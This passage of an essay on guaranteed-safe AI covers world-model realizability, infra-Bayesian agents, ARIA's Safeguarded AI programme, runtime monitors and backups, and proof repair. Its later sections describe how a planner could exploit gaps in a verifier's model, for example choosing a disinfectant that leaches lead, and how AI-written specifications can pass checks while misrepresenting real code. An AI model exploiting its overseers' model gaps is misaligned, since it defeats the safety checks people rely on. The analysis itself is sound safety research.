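Statisticians use the term "realizability" for the assumption that the set contains the true theory. In practice, it may be enough for the set to contain an adequate theory, but the bounds above require at least that.

If the assumption fails, Bayes' rule still produces confident answers. Suppose an alarm goes off on 60% of days, and two theories that start with equal weights put the rate at 50% and 80%. After 100 days with 60 alarms, the odds in favour of the 50% theory are about 4,700 to 1, although it is false. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that, with independent data, the posterior settles on whichever theories are closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used to compare models. Closeness here depends on how well a theory predicts the observed data, so the closest theory may leave out a hazard that isn't in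 the data.

Realizability is more plausible when the set of theories is enormous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set for Scientist AI, a proposed system that would predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Each theory is a causal model over the same collection of true-or-false statements in natural language, mathematics and code. Designers choose an event built from these statements to represent harm, so harm has a probability in every theory and the third theory's problem can't arise in that form. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that the set should contain a correct theory because programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific theory.

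A set of all describable models is a much better answer than a short list of hand-written ones. In 2017 nobody had published a model of Spectre, but people could already describe in English a processor that leaves traces of secret data in its cache, so the set would have included a model with that flaw.

However, the proposed prior can include the true theory and still give it very little weight, because it strongly favours short descriptions. Suppose each extra bit of length halves a theory's weight, and the true theory needs 100 bits more than the simplest one. Its prior is then at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. For the 2024 bound to hold with 95% probability, α would have to be below 4 × 10⁻³². The plausible set could then contain many strange theories that fit the data and predict disaster. More data would eliminate some of them, but not those that differ from the truth only in situations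 nobody has tested.

A sentence can also mean different things in different hypotheses. The words "a person is harmed" are the same in all of them, but something has to connect those words to the right events. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect the data to provide this connection, since a wrong interpretation would fit badly with paraphrases, measurements and contradictory reports. If the data leave the meaning open, the predictor should remain uncertain, which should make the guardrail more cautious. They present this as an assumption that researchers should test in any real system. It seems reasonable for familiar cases, but old reports about well-mixed rooms fit the average and the maximum equally well.

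Their safety theorem also measures danger by the posterior rather than by what actually happens. They say that whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards is a separate question.

### Theories about part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, doesn't require any hypothesis to describe the whole world correctly. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. For example, it might limit a pump's failure rate to 1% per step and allow anything to happen elsewhere. That hypothesis is true as long as it is right about the pump. An agent can still average over several hypotheses, but within each one it assumes the worst distribution in the set.

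Assuming the worst makes learning awkward. The worst distribution may change after an observation, so an agent might abandon a plan that it had good reason to adopt. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain the remedy. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a weight λ and a fixed amount b, and it values an outcome function f at

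λ × E_μ[f] + b.

The agent judges a policy by the lowest of these values. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent adds their contribution to b instead of discarding it. This keeps its later choices consistent with its earlier plan.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a choice between two options. One pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in risky worlds the better-paying option occasionally causes a huge loss. In an experiment where 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that started with an estimate of 1% had a median regret of about 610, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the true world. The infra-Bayesian agent's median was 9.6. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did equally well, so the advantage came from not relying on a bad prior. But the programmers had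 built risky worlds into the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses, so the experiment doesn't test hazards that are missing from every hypothesis.

David Dalrymple's early plan for guaranteed-safe AI relied on infra-Bayesian world models. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, explain that people then wouldn't have to assign a probability to every competing theory. They accept that this doesn't solve "unknown unknowns", and that the set of models would have to be large enough for reality to be close to one of them. They also report Kosoy's remark that only three people in the world fully understood the theory, which is a difficulty because many experts are supposed to check the model.

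The office building shows why unknown unknowns remain a problem. A hypothesis about carbon dioxide can leave everything else open, including smoke, even if nobody has thought of it. That doesn't weaken a proof of the carbon dioxide rule, which doesn't depend on smoke. But if the rule is "nobody is harmed by the air", the worst case includes air that kills everyone whatever the controller does, so no policy passes. To get a useful result, somebody has to specify which harms won't come from the rest of the world, and they can only list harms they have thought of.

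### Goals about computations

In Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, every hypothesis about the universe must also specify which computations the universe runs, and goals are defined in terms of those computations. This is meant to give goals something to refer to in every hypothesis. A program's mathematical definition doesn't mention atoms or quantum fields, so it stays the same when the physical theory changes. If a person's mind is a computation, "this person goes on living" could have a value in every hypothesis without a translation map like de Blanc's.

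This approach tries to remove the ontological crisis instead of repairing its effects, but it depends on a disputed view of the mind. Someone also has to identify which computation is a particular person, which is again the problem of choosing a bridge. Diamonds and clean water aren't computations in any obvious sense. In the original version of the theory, running an additional computation can never count as a loss, so that version can't directly express a ban on pain.

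Dalrymple considered the approach philosophically promising and perhaps necessary in the long run. For a system meant only to prevent catastrophes for a while, he preferred a fixed boundary between the agent and the world. He expected policies based on the physicalist version to break conservative safety rules, because they would optimize for consequences without limit and have too much information about their own situation. They would probably also be harder to compute.

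### The price of caution

Even when the true theory is in the set and everyone agrees on what counts as harm, caution can make a system useless. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. A hidden rule, one of 1,024 candidates, determines the average reward for each action, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion. When α was close to 0, the guardrail based on K rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. The paper lists how to limit this overcaution as an open problem, and suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

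Aryal and colleagues also measured regret in worlds that were 99% safe. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The extra regret may be acceptable to avoid a catastrophe in a nuclear plant, but probably not in a system that recommends films.

A guardrail might avoid blocking everything by comparing each action with doing nothing. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues use such a comparison, based on how much releasing an answer raises the log-odds of harm. The comparison can go wrong when harm is undefined. In the drug example, suppose that withholding the dose has a 0.001 chance of harm in each of the first two theories, and that the guardrail blocks any action that more than doubles the odds of harm. If "undefined" counts as safe for both choices, giving the dose multiplies the odds by 2.7, and the guardrail blocks it.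 If "undefined" counts as harmful for both, which looks like the more cautious assumption, the odds start much higher and rise by a factor of only 1.16, so the guardrail allows the riskier choice of giving the dose.

Engineers could count "undefined" as harmful for the dose and safe for withholding it, arguing that people have long experience of doing nothing. The dose then multiplies the odds by 13. But a dose that is exactly as safe as no dose under both readable theories would still multiply them by 11, so the guardrail would block that too. The guardrail can distinguish safe doses from dangerous ones only if the third theory is left out or somebody works out how to define harm to a patient in that theory's terms.

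## How can a world model be revised without losing the guarantee?

Checking many models at once can postpone a revision, but engineers will sometimes have to change the world model of a system that people already depend on. They have to notice that the model is inadequate, put the system into a safe state, change the model, restate the specification, redo the proof and approve the system for use again.

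Electricity grids are a good example because their models go out of date quickly. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a British research programme, lists updating grid models to include new rooftop solar panels as a possible application. Suppose an AI system decides when electric cars charge on Elm Street. A cable runs from a transformer past the near houses to the far houses, and no part of it can safely carry more than 100 kilowatts (kW). The world model was built before anyone had solar panels. It gives the cable a single load, the total power the houses draw, measured at the transformer. The specification requires this load to stay below 100 kW. That rule was sound when houses only drew power, because the stretch of cable next to the transformer carried the most.

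### Noticing that the model is inadequate

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a runtime monitor. The simplest kind compares readings with predictions. If the model predicts 40 to 60 kW for a certain hour and the meter reads 85 kW, the model is wrong, even though the cable is within its limit. Dalrymple adds that the monitor should focus on the quantities the safety proof relies on. If the proof assumes that at most 20 cars charge at once, the monitor should count cars.

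Now the residents of the far houses install solar panels. At noon on a sunny day, those houses produce 120 kW more than they use, while the near houses draw 150 kW because many cars are charging there. The meter at the transformer reads 30 kW. But the cable between the far and near houses carries 120 kW, which is 20% over the limit.

The panels arrived gradually, and the engineers kept lowering the model's figure for demand on sunny days to match the readings. The model therefore predicts 30 kW, and the monitor raises no alarm. The model still predicts the reading well, but the reading, which used to be the highest power anywhere in the cable, is now only the difference between what one group of houses draws and what the other supplies. A second meter halfway along the street would expose the problem, but nobody relying on the old model had a reason to install one.

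A better monitor would check the assumption behind the rule, which is that houses only draw power. The electricity meters in the far houses would show that this is false on the first sunny day. But the monitor can check the assumption only if somebody wrote it down, so engineers should record why they think a measurement is sufficient as well as what its value should be.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a second safeguard, time-limited deployment. When the period ends, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. But running the same verifier on the same model will give the same result every month. On Elm Street, the review would help only if someone walked down the street to look for equipment that isn't in the model.

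### Moving to a safe state

Switching off a system can be dangerous, for example when it is controlling a moving car. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In their driving example, the backup has a more restricted specification than the main controller, and its world model rests on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The main controller might have to follow a route and obey every traffic rule, for instance, while the backup only has to stop without hitting anything, and without relying on other drivers to stay in their lanes. There can be several levels of backup, each less capable and more cautious than the one before.

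Weaker assumptions protect against many errors in the main model, but somebody still has to define "safe state" in a model's terms. The obvious backup on Elm Street turns off every car charger, which in the old model can only reduce the load. But if ten cars are charging at the far houses at 7 kW each, they use 70 kW of the 120 kW surplus, and the far stretch of cable carries only 50 kW. Turning the chargers off would raise that to 120 kW and cause the overload the backup was meant to prevent.

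The meter at the transformer can't detect this. If the near houses draw 80 kW while the far cars are charging, the meter reads 30 kW, the same as when the cable was already overloaded.

A circuit breaker on each stretch would be a better backup. It cuts the power when more than 100 kW flows in either direction, whatever the cause, so it would also work with equipment nobody has invented yet. But some houses would lose power, which is serious for anyone who depends on medical equipment at home. Few systems have a backup this simple, but engineers can at least prefer backups whose safety depends on as little of the model as possible.

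### What ARIA is building

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, is paying for tools that would help engineers change their models. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme has a budget of £59 million, according to the programme's web page. Work began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and Nora Ammann has since taken over.

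The 2024 plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI-assisted safeguard that would keep an AI agent within agreed specifications. Dalrymple hoped a successful demonstration would help build a worldwide scientific consensus for using the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

He proposed that the programme write a meta-ontology, a common framework in which people can define many different ontologies. He preferred this to a fixed ontology because a list of the kinds of things in the world would never be complete. Differential equations are a simple example of a meta-ontology, since the same mathematics can describe temperatures, populations or voltages. The programme's framework was meant to include them, along with Markov processes, causal models and several other modelling languages. Experts could then connect models from different fields, so that a lockdown in an epidemic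 model would change electricity demand in a grid model.

A meta-ontology would help with revisions because engineers could write the old model, the new model and a translation between them in one language, and a program could check whether the translation makes sense. But the meta-ontology wouldn't supply the translation, because it would allow both "the load on the cable" and "the flow in each stretch" as variables and wouldn't determine which of them a safety rule should mention.

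Dalrymple also wanted version control for models and specifications, meaning software that records every change and lets people work on separate copies, called branches, and merge them later. Engineers already use detailed computer models of machines and buildings, known as digital twins, but ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) judged existing digital-twin languages inadequate for version-controlling probabilistic models.

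In *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the programme's thesis from May 2026, Ammann describes two large changes of direction. First, ARIA moved into tools the £18 million it had set aside for training specialised AI systems to build models and find proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably "come online soon by default". Second, Ammann writes that the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, because a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely.

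The political change matters for time-limited deployment and backups because a developer who has not agreed to use a gatekeeper is not obliged to stop when the model proves inadequate. The move to cybersecurity also postpones some of the hardest tests of model revision. ARIA cancelled the planned second round of funding for applications such as energy and supply chains, where the models include people and their surroundings. Ammann still hopes to reach those areas later. Vilkinsons (2026) notes in *Safeguarded AI* that the new thesis moves away from using machine learning to build world models. Vilkinsons's company, HASH, which leads the programme's research on how people and AI work together, is itself continuing to work on building world models this way.

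The plans for version control have become more specific. Ammann wants a database that stores models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text. It should have these features:

- **Merges that name the problem.** If two branches conflict, the database identifies the constraint they violate.
- **Writes that need a proof.** The database can refuse a change unless a valid proof comes with it, so every stored theorem follows from the axioms.
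- **Incremental checking.** Adding a fact doesn't require the database to check everything again.

These are design goals for software that ARIA's contractors are still building. The first would help on Elm Street. Suppose one engineer enters the solar panels as negative demand, while another, on a separate branch, adds the condition "demand is never negative" because the safety proof relies on it. A tool that merges text would accept both changes if they were on different lines. Ammann's database should reject the merge and report the condition, which is the assumption that had failed. The engineers could then find the flaw in the rule, unless they deleted the condition instead.

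Ammann wants people and AI systems to develop models and specifications together, with people steering and auditing the work. As AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore calls for tools that help people audit them by revealing edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

### Why ordinary version control is not enough

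In *version controlling worldmodels in safeguarded AI*, Dougherty (2024) asked on a mailing list why the programme couldn't just use git, the standard version control system for software, and lockfiles. A lockfile lists the exact version of every component a project uses, including the components of those components.

This would already solve one problem. Ammann points out that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them. A lockfile could identify the versions of the model, specification and controller that a certificate covers. Anyone could then see that the certificate for Elm Street refers to a model from before the panels.

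Owen Lynch, who was working on the theory, replied that git compares files line by line, but engineers need to know which entities and laws somebody has added or removed. He also wanted to track individual parts of a model. Dougherty added that live data makes it hard to go back to the state before an error. If a model takes in a continuously changing inflation rate, a saved version of its code doesn't record which rate the model was using.

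Dalrymple suggested storing each change as the part that two versions share, the part that the engineers deleted and the part that they added, with notes about the intended rewrite. He acknowledged that this still compares the form of the models more than their meaning. On Elm Street, both versions might contain a variable called "load", and the comparison would list it as shared even if its meaning had changed. The engineers could record the new meaning in the notes, but somebody would have to notice the change first.

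Dougherty and Lynch agreed that a first version could make do with existing tools. Lynch still wanted to start on the theory early, because he thought a poor design would become a huge burden for the programme later.

### Two tables

Database engineers have long dealt with a similar problem. A database's schema defines its tables, their columns and how rows refer to one another. Schema migration means changing the schema and moving the existing data into the new one. In an appendix to his plan, Dalrymple asks for version control that covers such changes. Ammann compares the programme's most ambitious goal to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind most modern databases.

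The old model of Elm Street fits into two tables. "Cables" has one row for each cable, with its limit. "Houses" has one row for each house, with its cable and its demand:

| House | Cable | Demand (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elm Street | 3 |
| 2 | Elm Street | 2 |

The safety rule adds up the demand of all houses on a cable and compares the total with the limit. In the new schema, "Stretches" replaces "Cables" and has a limit for each stretch of cable. "Connections" replaces "Houses" and records each house's stretch, its use of power and its solar output. The migration has several steps:

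| Step | Can a program do it? |
|---|---|
| Create the stretches and assign each house to one | Yes, given a map of the cable |
| Check that every house refers to an existing stretch | Yes |
| Copy the limit of 100 kW to each stretch | Yes, once somebody confirms that the wire is the same throughout |
| Divide demand into use and output | No, because a demand of 2 kW could be a use of 2 and no output, or a use of 5 and an output of 3 |
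| Restate the safety rule | No, because somebody has to decide what "load" should mean |

New measurements can settle the division of demand. The last step needs a decision that is easy to overlook. To keep old programs working after a migration, engineers often define a view, which is a table calculated from other tables. A view called "Houses", with demand equal to use minus output, would let the old rule run unchanged. At noon on the sunny day, the total would be 30 kW, and the rule would pass. This is the kind of silent failure described earlier, caused here by a standard and usually good practice.

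If the engineers know the limit is there to stop the cable overheating, the new rule isn't hard to find. A cable heats up whichever way the power flows, so the flow in each stretch has to stay below 100 kW in either direction. An AI system could probably propose this rule, and an electrician could confirm it in a minute.

Other rules are harder. Suppose the specification also requires that no household lose its electricity supply, and the controller can protect the cable by disconnecting a household's solar panels. The household still gets power from the grid but has to pay for it. The residents and the electricity company have to decide between them whether that counts as losing its supply, because the question never came up when nobody had panels and it isn't one of electrical engineering.

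### Redoing the proof

Once the specification is settled, engineers can try to adapt the old proof instead of starting again, which computer scientists call proof repair. The road junction in the first example of guaranteed-safe AI can illustrate this. Its certificate gave the states "waiting" and "crossing" the number 0.00004 each, and no state's number could be smaller than the average of the numbers one step later.

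Suppose new data show that the chance of a driver running the red light is up to 0.00002 per second, twice the old figure. For "crossing", the average one step later is now

0.00002 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.74998 × 0.00004 = 0.0000499992,

which is more than 0.00004, so the check fails there. Raising the number for "crossing" to 0.00008 repairs it, because the average is then 0.0000799984. But a waiting car always starts to cross, so the number for "waiting" is now too small and has to rise to 0.00008 as well. The numbers for "car gone" and "collision" don't change. The repaired certificate proves that the chance of a collision is at most 8 in 100,000.

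The repair started at the state whose behaviour had changed and moved back to the state that leads to it. In a large model, the repair might stop after a few states or spread through most of the certificate. Incremental checking saves time only if the repair stops early.

Proofs about real software used to take so much work that even a small repair could be a large project. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the seL4 microkernel needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of 8 to 1 for CompCert, a verified compiler. These figures are for first proofs, and a revision normally reuses much of the old proof. But redoing even a tenth of seL4's proof at the original rate would take two person-years. Ammann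 acknowledges that the effort has scaled poorly with system size, and places verified software that survives real-world changes among the programme's more ambitious goals.

AI has greatly reduced the work of writing machine-checked proofs. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models turned a recent result in financial mathematics into more than 100,000 lines of checked proof in three weeks, mostly while Traytel was on holiday. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem.

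The most relevant case is a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem, described in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Tom Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). They cover 239 test programs (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026) and show that these exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs hold relative to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

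None of these projects measured the cost of repairing a proof after a change of model. But they suggest an upper limit, which is the cost of having an AI system write a new proof. If that takes days, engineers no longer have a strong financial reason to keep an outdated model just because they have a proof about it. The new theorem may be harder to prove than the old one, since a more detailed model includes more things that can go wrong.

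### What cheap proofs leave undone

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs are an ideal task for language models because a small, trusted program rejects any wrong proof. No similar program rejects wrong specifications. Wayne (2026) notes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Traytel, for example, calls himself quite clueless about financial mathematics and says he can't discuss the mathematical side of his project's result. The proof checker guarantees that the theorem follows from its definitions, but someone who knows the field has to judge whether those definitions are right.

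AI systems can write models and specifications too, but they are much less reliable at this. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports on a benchmark called SysMoBench. Its developers asked Claude to model how the program Etcd implements Raft, a method that lets several computers agree on a shared record. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, the results were nearly 100% correct in form, but only about 46% matched the real code. An AI system asked to update the model of Elm Street might similarly produce a well-formed model of a typical street rather than of Elm Street itself.

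Restating a rule can go wrong in the same way. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI system had to translate the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The system restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies the condition 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable. The restriction changed which numbers the statement covered while barely changing its wording, as happens when engineers revise an ontology.

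Such errors are common, at least in mathematics. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful. If both figures are percentages of all the statements, about a third of the translations that compiled were wrong. Checking the work with a second AI system only partly helps. In another study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in software specifications.

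Proofs that take little effort can still make the human part easier. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could look for cases where two candidate specifications differ. On Elm Street, a system could show the engineers the sunny noon, with 30 kW at the transformer and 120 kW in the far stretch, and ask whether that is acceptable. Most people would find this easier than comparing two formulas. As in the divided office, this method covers only the readings that somebody has thought of, but an AI system can propose many.

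Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the effort guaranteed-safe AI requires will be spread over time, because once people have good specifications and verification methods, they can check each new AI system with little extra work. This argument is persuasive when the AI system changes and the world model stays the same. But when the world model changes, people have to redo part of the specification, and AI reduces that work much less than it reduces the work of producing proofs.

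### Approving the new version

Under Dalrymple's plan, groups of people representing everyone affected would discuss which risks are acceptable and make the final "go/no-go" decision about each new deployment. Ammann regards keeping such decisions legitimate and open to challenge as an unsolved problem.

These people can't read 180 million lines of proof and don't need to. For Elm Street, they need a short list of what has changed in meaning. It should say that the limit now applies to each stretch of cable, that the backup is now a circuit breaker, and whether disconnecting solar panels counts as cutting off a household.

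Even a short list takes time to discuss. Suppose a revision once took 20 weeks for the proof and two weeks for the decisions. If AI cuts the proof to a day, the revision still takes about two weeks, and speeding up the proof further would save almost no time. Expiring permissions also put pressure on the people who decide. If the old permission expires before they decide, the street has to rely on its backup, and the company may be tempted to renew the old version for another month.

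Automatically approving minor revisions, such as those that adjust numbers but leave the variables and the specification alone, would save time but is not always safe. It would have been safe for the road junction, as long as the new bound was still acceptable. On Elm Street, however, the engineers made this kind of revision whenever they lowered the figure for demand on sunny days. Each adjustment improved the predictions and would have passed an automatic check, but together they hid the solar panels. Before approving a change in a number, somebody should therefore find out why it changed.

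## Does keeping the world model outside the agent remove the problem?

The engineers on Elm Street could take two weeks to decide what their safety rule should mean in the new model, because the charging controller had no part in revising the model. In the Friendly AI version of the problem, the agent replaces its own model and has to decide what its goal now means. So the ontological crisis might disappear if people, rather than the agent, control the model.

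Supporters and critics of guaranteed-safe AI have argued at length about its world models. A few came close to making this comparison, but none appear to have made it explicitly, so it is mostly an inference from the two designs.

David Dalrymple's example of supplying clean water can illustrate both designs. Suppose an AI system runs a town's waterworks, and in its world model "clean" means that the water contains few germs and not too much disinfectant. The modellers left out lead because there is none in the river or at the waterworks. But some old houses have lead pipes, and a mineral crust inside the pipes keeps the lead out of the water. A cheaper disinfectant would kill germs just as well but would slowly dissolve the crust.

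| | Friendly AI agent | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whose ontology changes? | The agent's own | The ontology of a separate model that people can read |
| Who makes the change and restates the goal? | The agent | Engineers, with help from AI tools |
| When? | Whenever the agent learns enough, perhaps in the middle of a task | After people have reviewed the change |
| What if the old goal has no clear translation? | The agent may pursue a distorted goal | The verifier issues no certificate, and the system doesn't act |

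The two cases differ less in timing than the table suggests, since de Blanc's agent also has to resolve the crisis before it can make plans. The important difference is that de Blanc's agent chooses the resolution itself. In the worst case described in LessWrong's article *Ontological Crisis*, an agent that chooses badly keeps using its old goals, and nobody notices the problem until something goes wrong.

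### What people gain by holding the model

Dalrymple planned for such revisions from the start. His 2022 outline, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, stores people's preferences separately from the world model. He notes that the preferences will need to be "rebased" when the model changes, a programming term for reapplying one's own edits on top of a newer version of a program. Translating the goal thus becomes a planned task with human reviewers.

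If the job fails, the system can refuse to act. Dalrymple thought that if one of the plan's main hypotheses were false, people would discover this before deployment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, similarly argues that an AI system that can't prove its plan safe "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

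The specification also doesn't have to stay right for as long as a Friendly AI's goal, which had to remain right indefinitely. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. Rules used so briefly may never have to be applied under a new ontology. Kolly and Segerie add that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

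Dalrymple also hoped that people could check the ontology and the specification even when a plan was too complicated for anyone to follow, because scientific principles and requirements are usually much simpler than engineering blueprints. At the waterworks, a chemist could read the model's list of substances in an afternoon but might never understand a schedule for thousands of valves. The chemist might even notice that lead is missing, though it is easier to check the items on a list than to think of what isn't there.

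In a comment on the outline, Dalrymple went further and proposed that people should understand everything an AI system learns before it has large effects on the world. Developers would discard whatever people couldn't understand. He expected this to work for world models but not for policies. The rules of Go are easy to learn, for instance, but the best way to play may be too complex for anyone to understand.

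These are good answers to the crisis de Blanc described, because no program has to decide alone what its goal means. But the discarded knowledge may include the reason a plan is dangerous.

### A planner that knows more than the model

Suppose the waterworks' planner is a neural network whose training data included most of the chemical literature. Engineers ask it for the cheapest plan that the verifier will accept, and it proposes the cheaper disinfectant. The verifier predicts few germs and an acceptable level of disinfectant, so it issues a certificate. A few months later, people's tap water contains lead.

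As in Wentworth's example of the ghosts, the planner has one ontology and the model that the verifier uses has another, and no step in the procedure compares them. This happened without anyone revising the model and without the specification ever becoming undefined. It can happen even if the planner isn't hostile.

This is worse than the original problem in one respect. A Friendly AI agent that learned about lead would have both the goal and the new information, so it might work out that clean water shouldn't contain lead. In the guaranteed-safe design, the planner has the information, but only people can change the rule, and they don't know that they need to.

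The 2022 outline includes AI tools that would help people find mistakes. Some would search for courses of events that meet every requirement but people would reject, and others for events that the model allows but people find surprising. Such tools could expose many bad rules. However, they describe events in the model's vocabulary, so their examples for the waterworks would not include lead. Asking an AI system with broader knowledge what the model leaves out would be more useful. If people don't trust the planner, they would have to ask a different system or check the answers themselves.

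Dalrymple's outline has a partial defence against the mismatch. In a footnote, Dalrymple specifies that the formal world model would be the main planner's "sole source of information". A planner trained entirely inside the model can't learn about lead, so it can't deliberately exploit the model's omission of it. But it could still choose the cheaper disinfectant by accident, because the two are equally safe in the model.

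It may also be hard to keep the planner so ignorant. In Kolly and Segerie's description of the plan, pretrained language models supply the planner's first ideas, and these models have learned about many things that the world model omits. Dalrymple also conceded that an AI might find gaps in a scientific theory and deduce the real dynamics, though he expected few such gaps.

Omohundro expects powerful AI systems to look for weaknesses in the model and exploit them. An attack can also come from below the level the model describes, as with Rowhammer. An engineer's calculations for a steel beam, for example, assume the factory made the beam properly, so someone who tampers with the factory can make the beam fail even though the calculations are correct. Omohundro therefore wants models to include the ways their own assumptions could fail. He also wants engineers to be able to update systems with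 new knowledge, and ideally to detect attempts to push a system outside the conditions where its model is valid.

### How good does the model have to be?

In an online discussion of the 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, a critic argued that a useful world model would have to be about as intelligent as the AI system it was meant to check. Otherwise, for example, it couldn't distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown flaw. People would then have to build a readable model with the abilities of a frontier AI system, which the critic thought was probably unworkable even with vast amounts of AI labour.

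A defender of the paper replied that the model has to predict only the variables in the safety specification, and only for outputs the AI system might produce. The defender gave the example of chess, where learning the rules is much easier than learning to play well. Developers could train one network to predict legal moves and a second to play. They could estimate how often the first network is wrong, then prove that the second can't lose within a certain number of moves if the first's predictions are correct. If the first network made a wrong prediction during a game, they could shut the second down. The defender accepted that the second network might exploit the first's errors, but considered the guarantee much stronger than one based on human testers trying to beat the second network.

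Chess suits this argument because everything relevant to losing happens on the board. The critic pointed out that real-world safety variables can depend on almost anything. At the waterworks, "nobody falls ill" is one variable, but predicting it requires knowledge of germs, pipes, plumbing and medicine.

The defender agreed that complex safety properties would probably need a very capable model, but argued that many useful ones would not. Engineers can already prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the Earth's climate. The critic answered that existing methods already handle such cases, and that a model good enough to go well beyond them would have to be highly intelligent. So the dispute is largely about how much valuable work is beyond existing methods but doesn't require a model of everything. The defender suggested drug safety as an example,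 where a detailed model of the human body could support proofs about new chemicals even if the AI system designing them knew many things the model didn't cover.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) considers that kind of model very far off. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered a single, unusually simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The essay also describes the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that the program wouldn't fail because of certain internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis the essay cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, about half of which have failed. Perfect software would therefore reduce the chance of failure only from about 50% to 40%.

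The first comment under the essay objected that the essay had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the one in the 2024 paper. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make any pathogen on a list of known ones doesn't require simulating a body. The objection is fair, and the narrower claim is far easier to prove. But a system that knew more biology than the people who compiled the list might design a pathogen that isn't on it, and the proof, though still valid, wouldn't rule that pathogen out.

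In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a developer of software-testing tools complained that guaranteed-safe AI hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because its supporters still have to show that the world model matches the world. The speaker's example was the recent discovery of RNA in the human gut that assembles itself into rectangles, whose purpose nobody understands. A model of human biology written a few years earlier would have had no variable for it. The speaker would rather researchers worked directly on identifying threats and determining whether each is a real danger.

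Moving the problem can still be worthwhile because, as Ammann argues, critics can find the assumptions in a written model. But the complaint is correct that a proof provides no evidence about what the list should contain.

Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental limits as well as practical ones. Young shows that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. A similar objection is based on the halting problem, the theorem that no program can determine whether every other program eventually stops. Omohundro replied that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design theirs to be easy to verify. This works for computer programs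 and chips, but the gut and the old pipes under a town weren't designed to be easy to verify.

### When the world changes faster than the model

Human review also takes time, and AI may leave people less time for it. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's explanation worried that any new scientific knowledge could invalidate the world model. Developers might then have to retrain the planner, and the commenter suspected that training it even once would be too expensive. This comment came closest in these discussions to describing an ontological crisis in guaranteed-safe AI, but it is about the cost of training, not what the specification would mean afterwards.

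Dalrymple expected that the people and AI systems building the model would mostly consolidate existing science. His own system would then cause few revisions, but other AI systems could still make discoveries, and companies could use those discoveries to change the surroundings that the model describes. If each revision takes two weeks, and the waterworks runs on a simple backup in the meantime, then one important discovery a year would put it on the backup about 4% of the time. With a discovery every two weeks, it would always be on the backup, unless its owners chose to run it on a model they knew was out of date.

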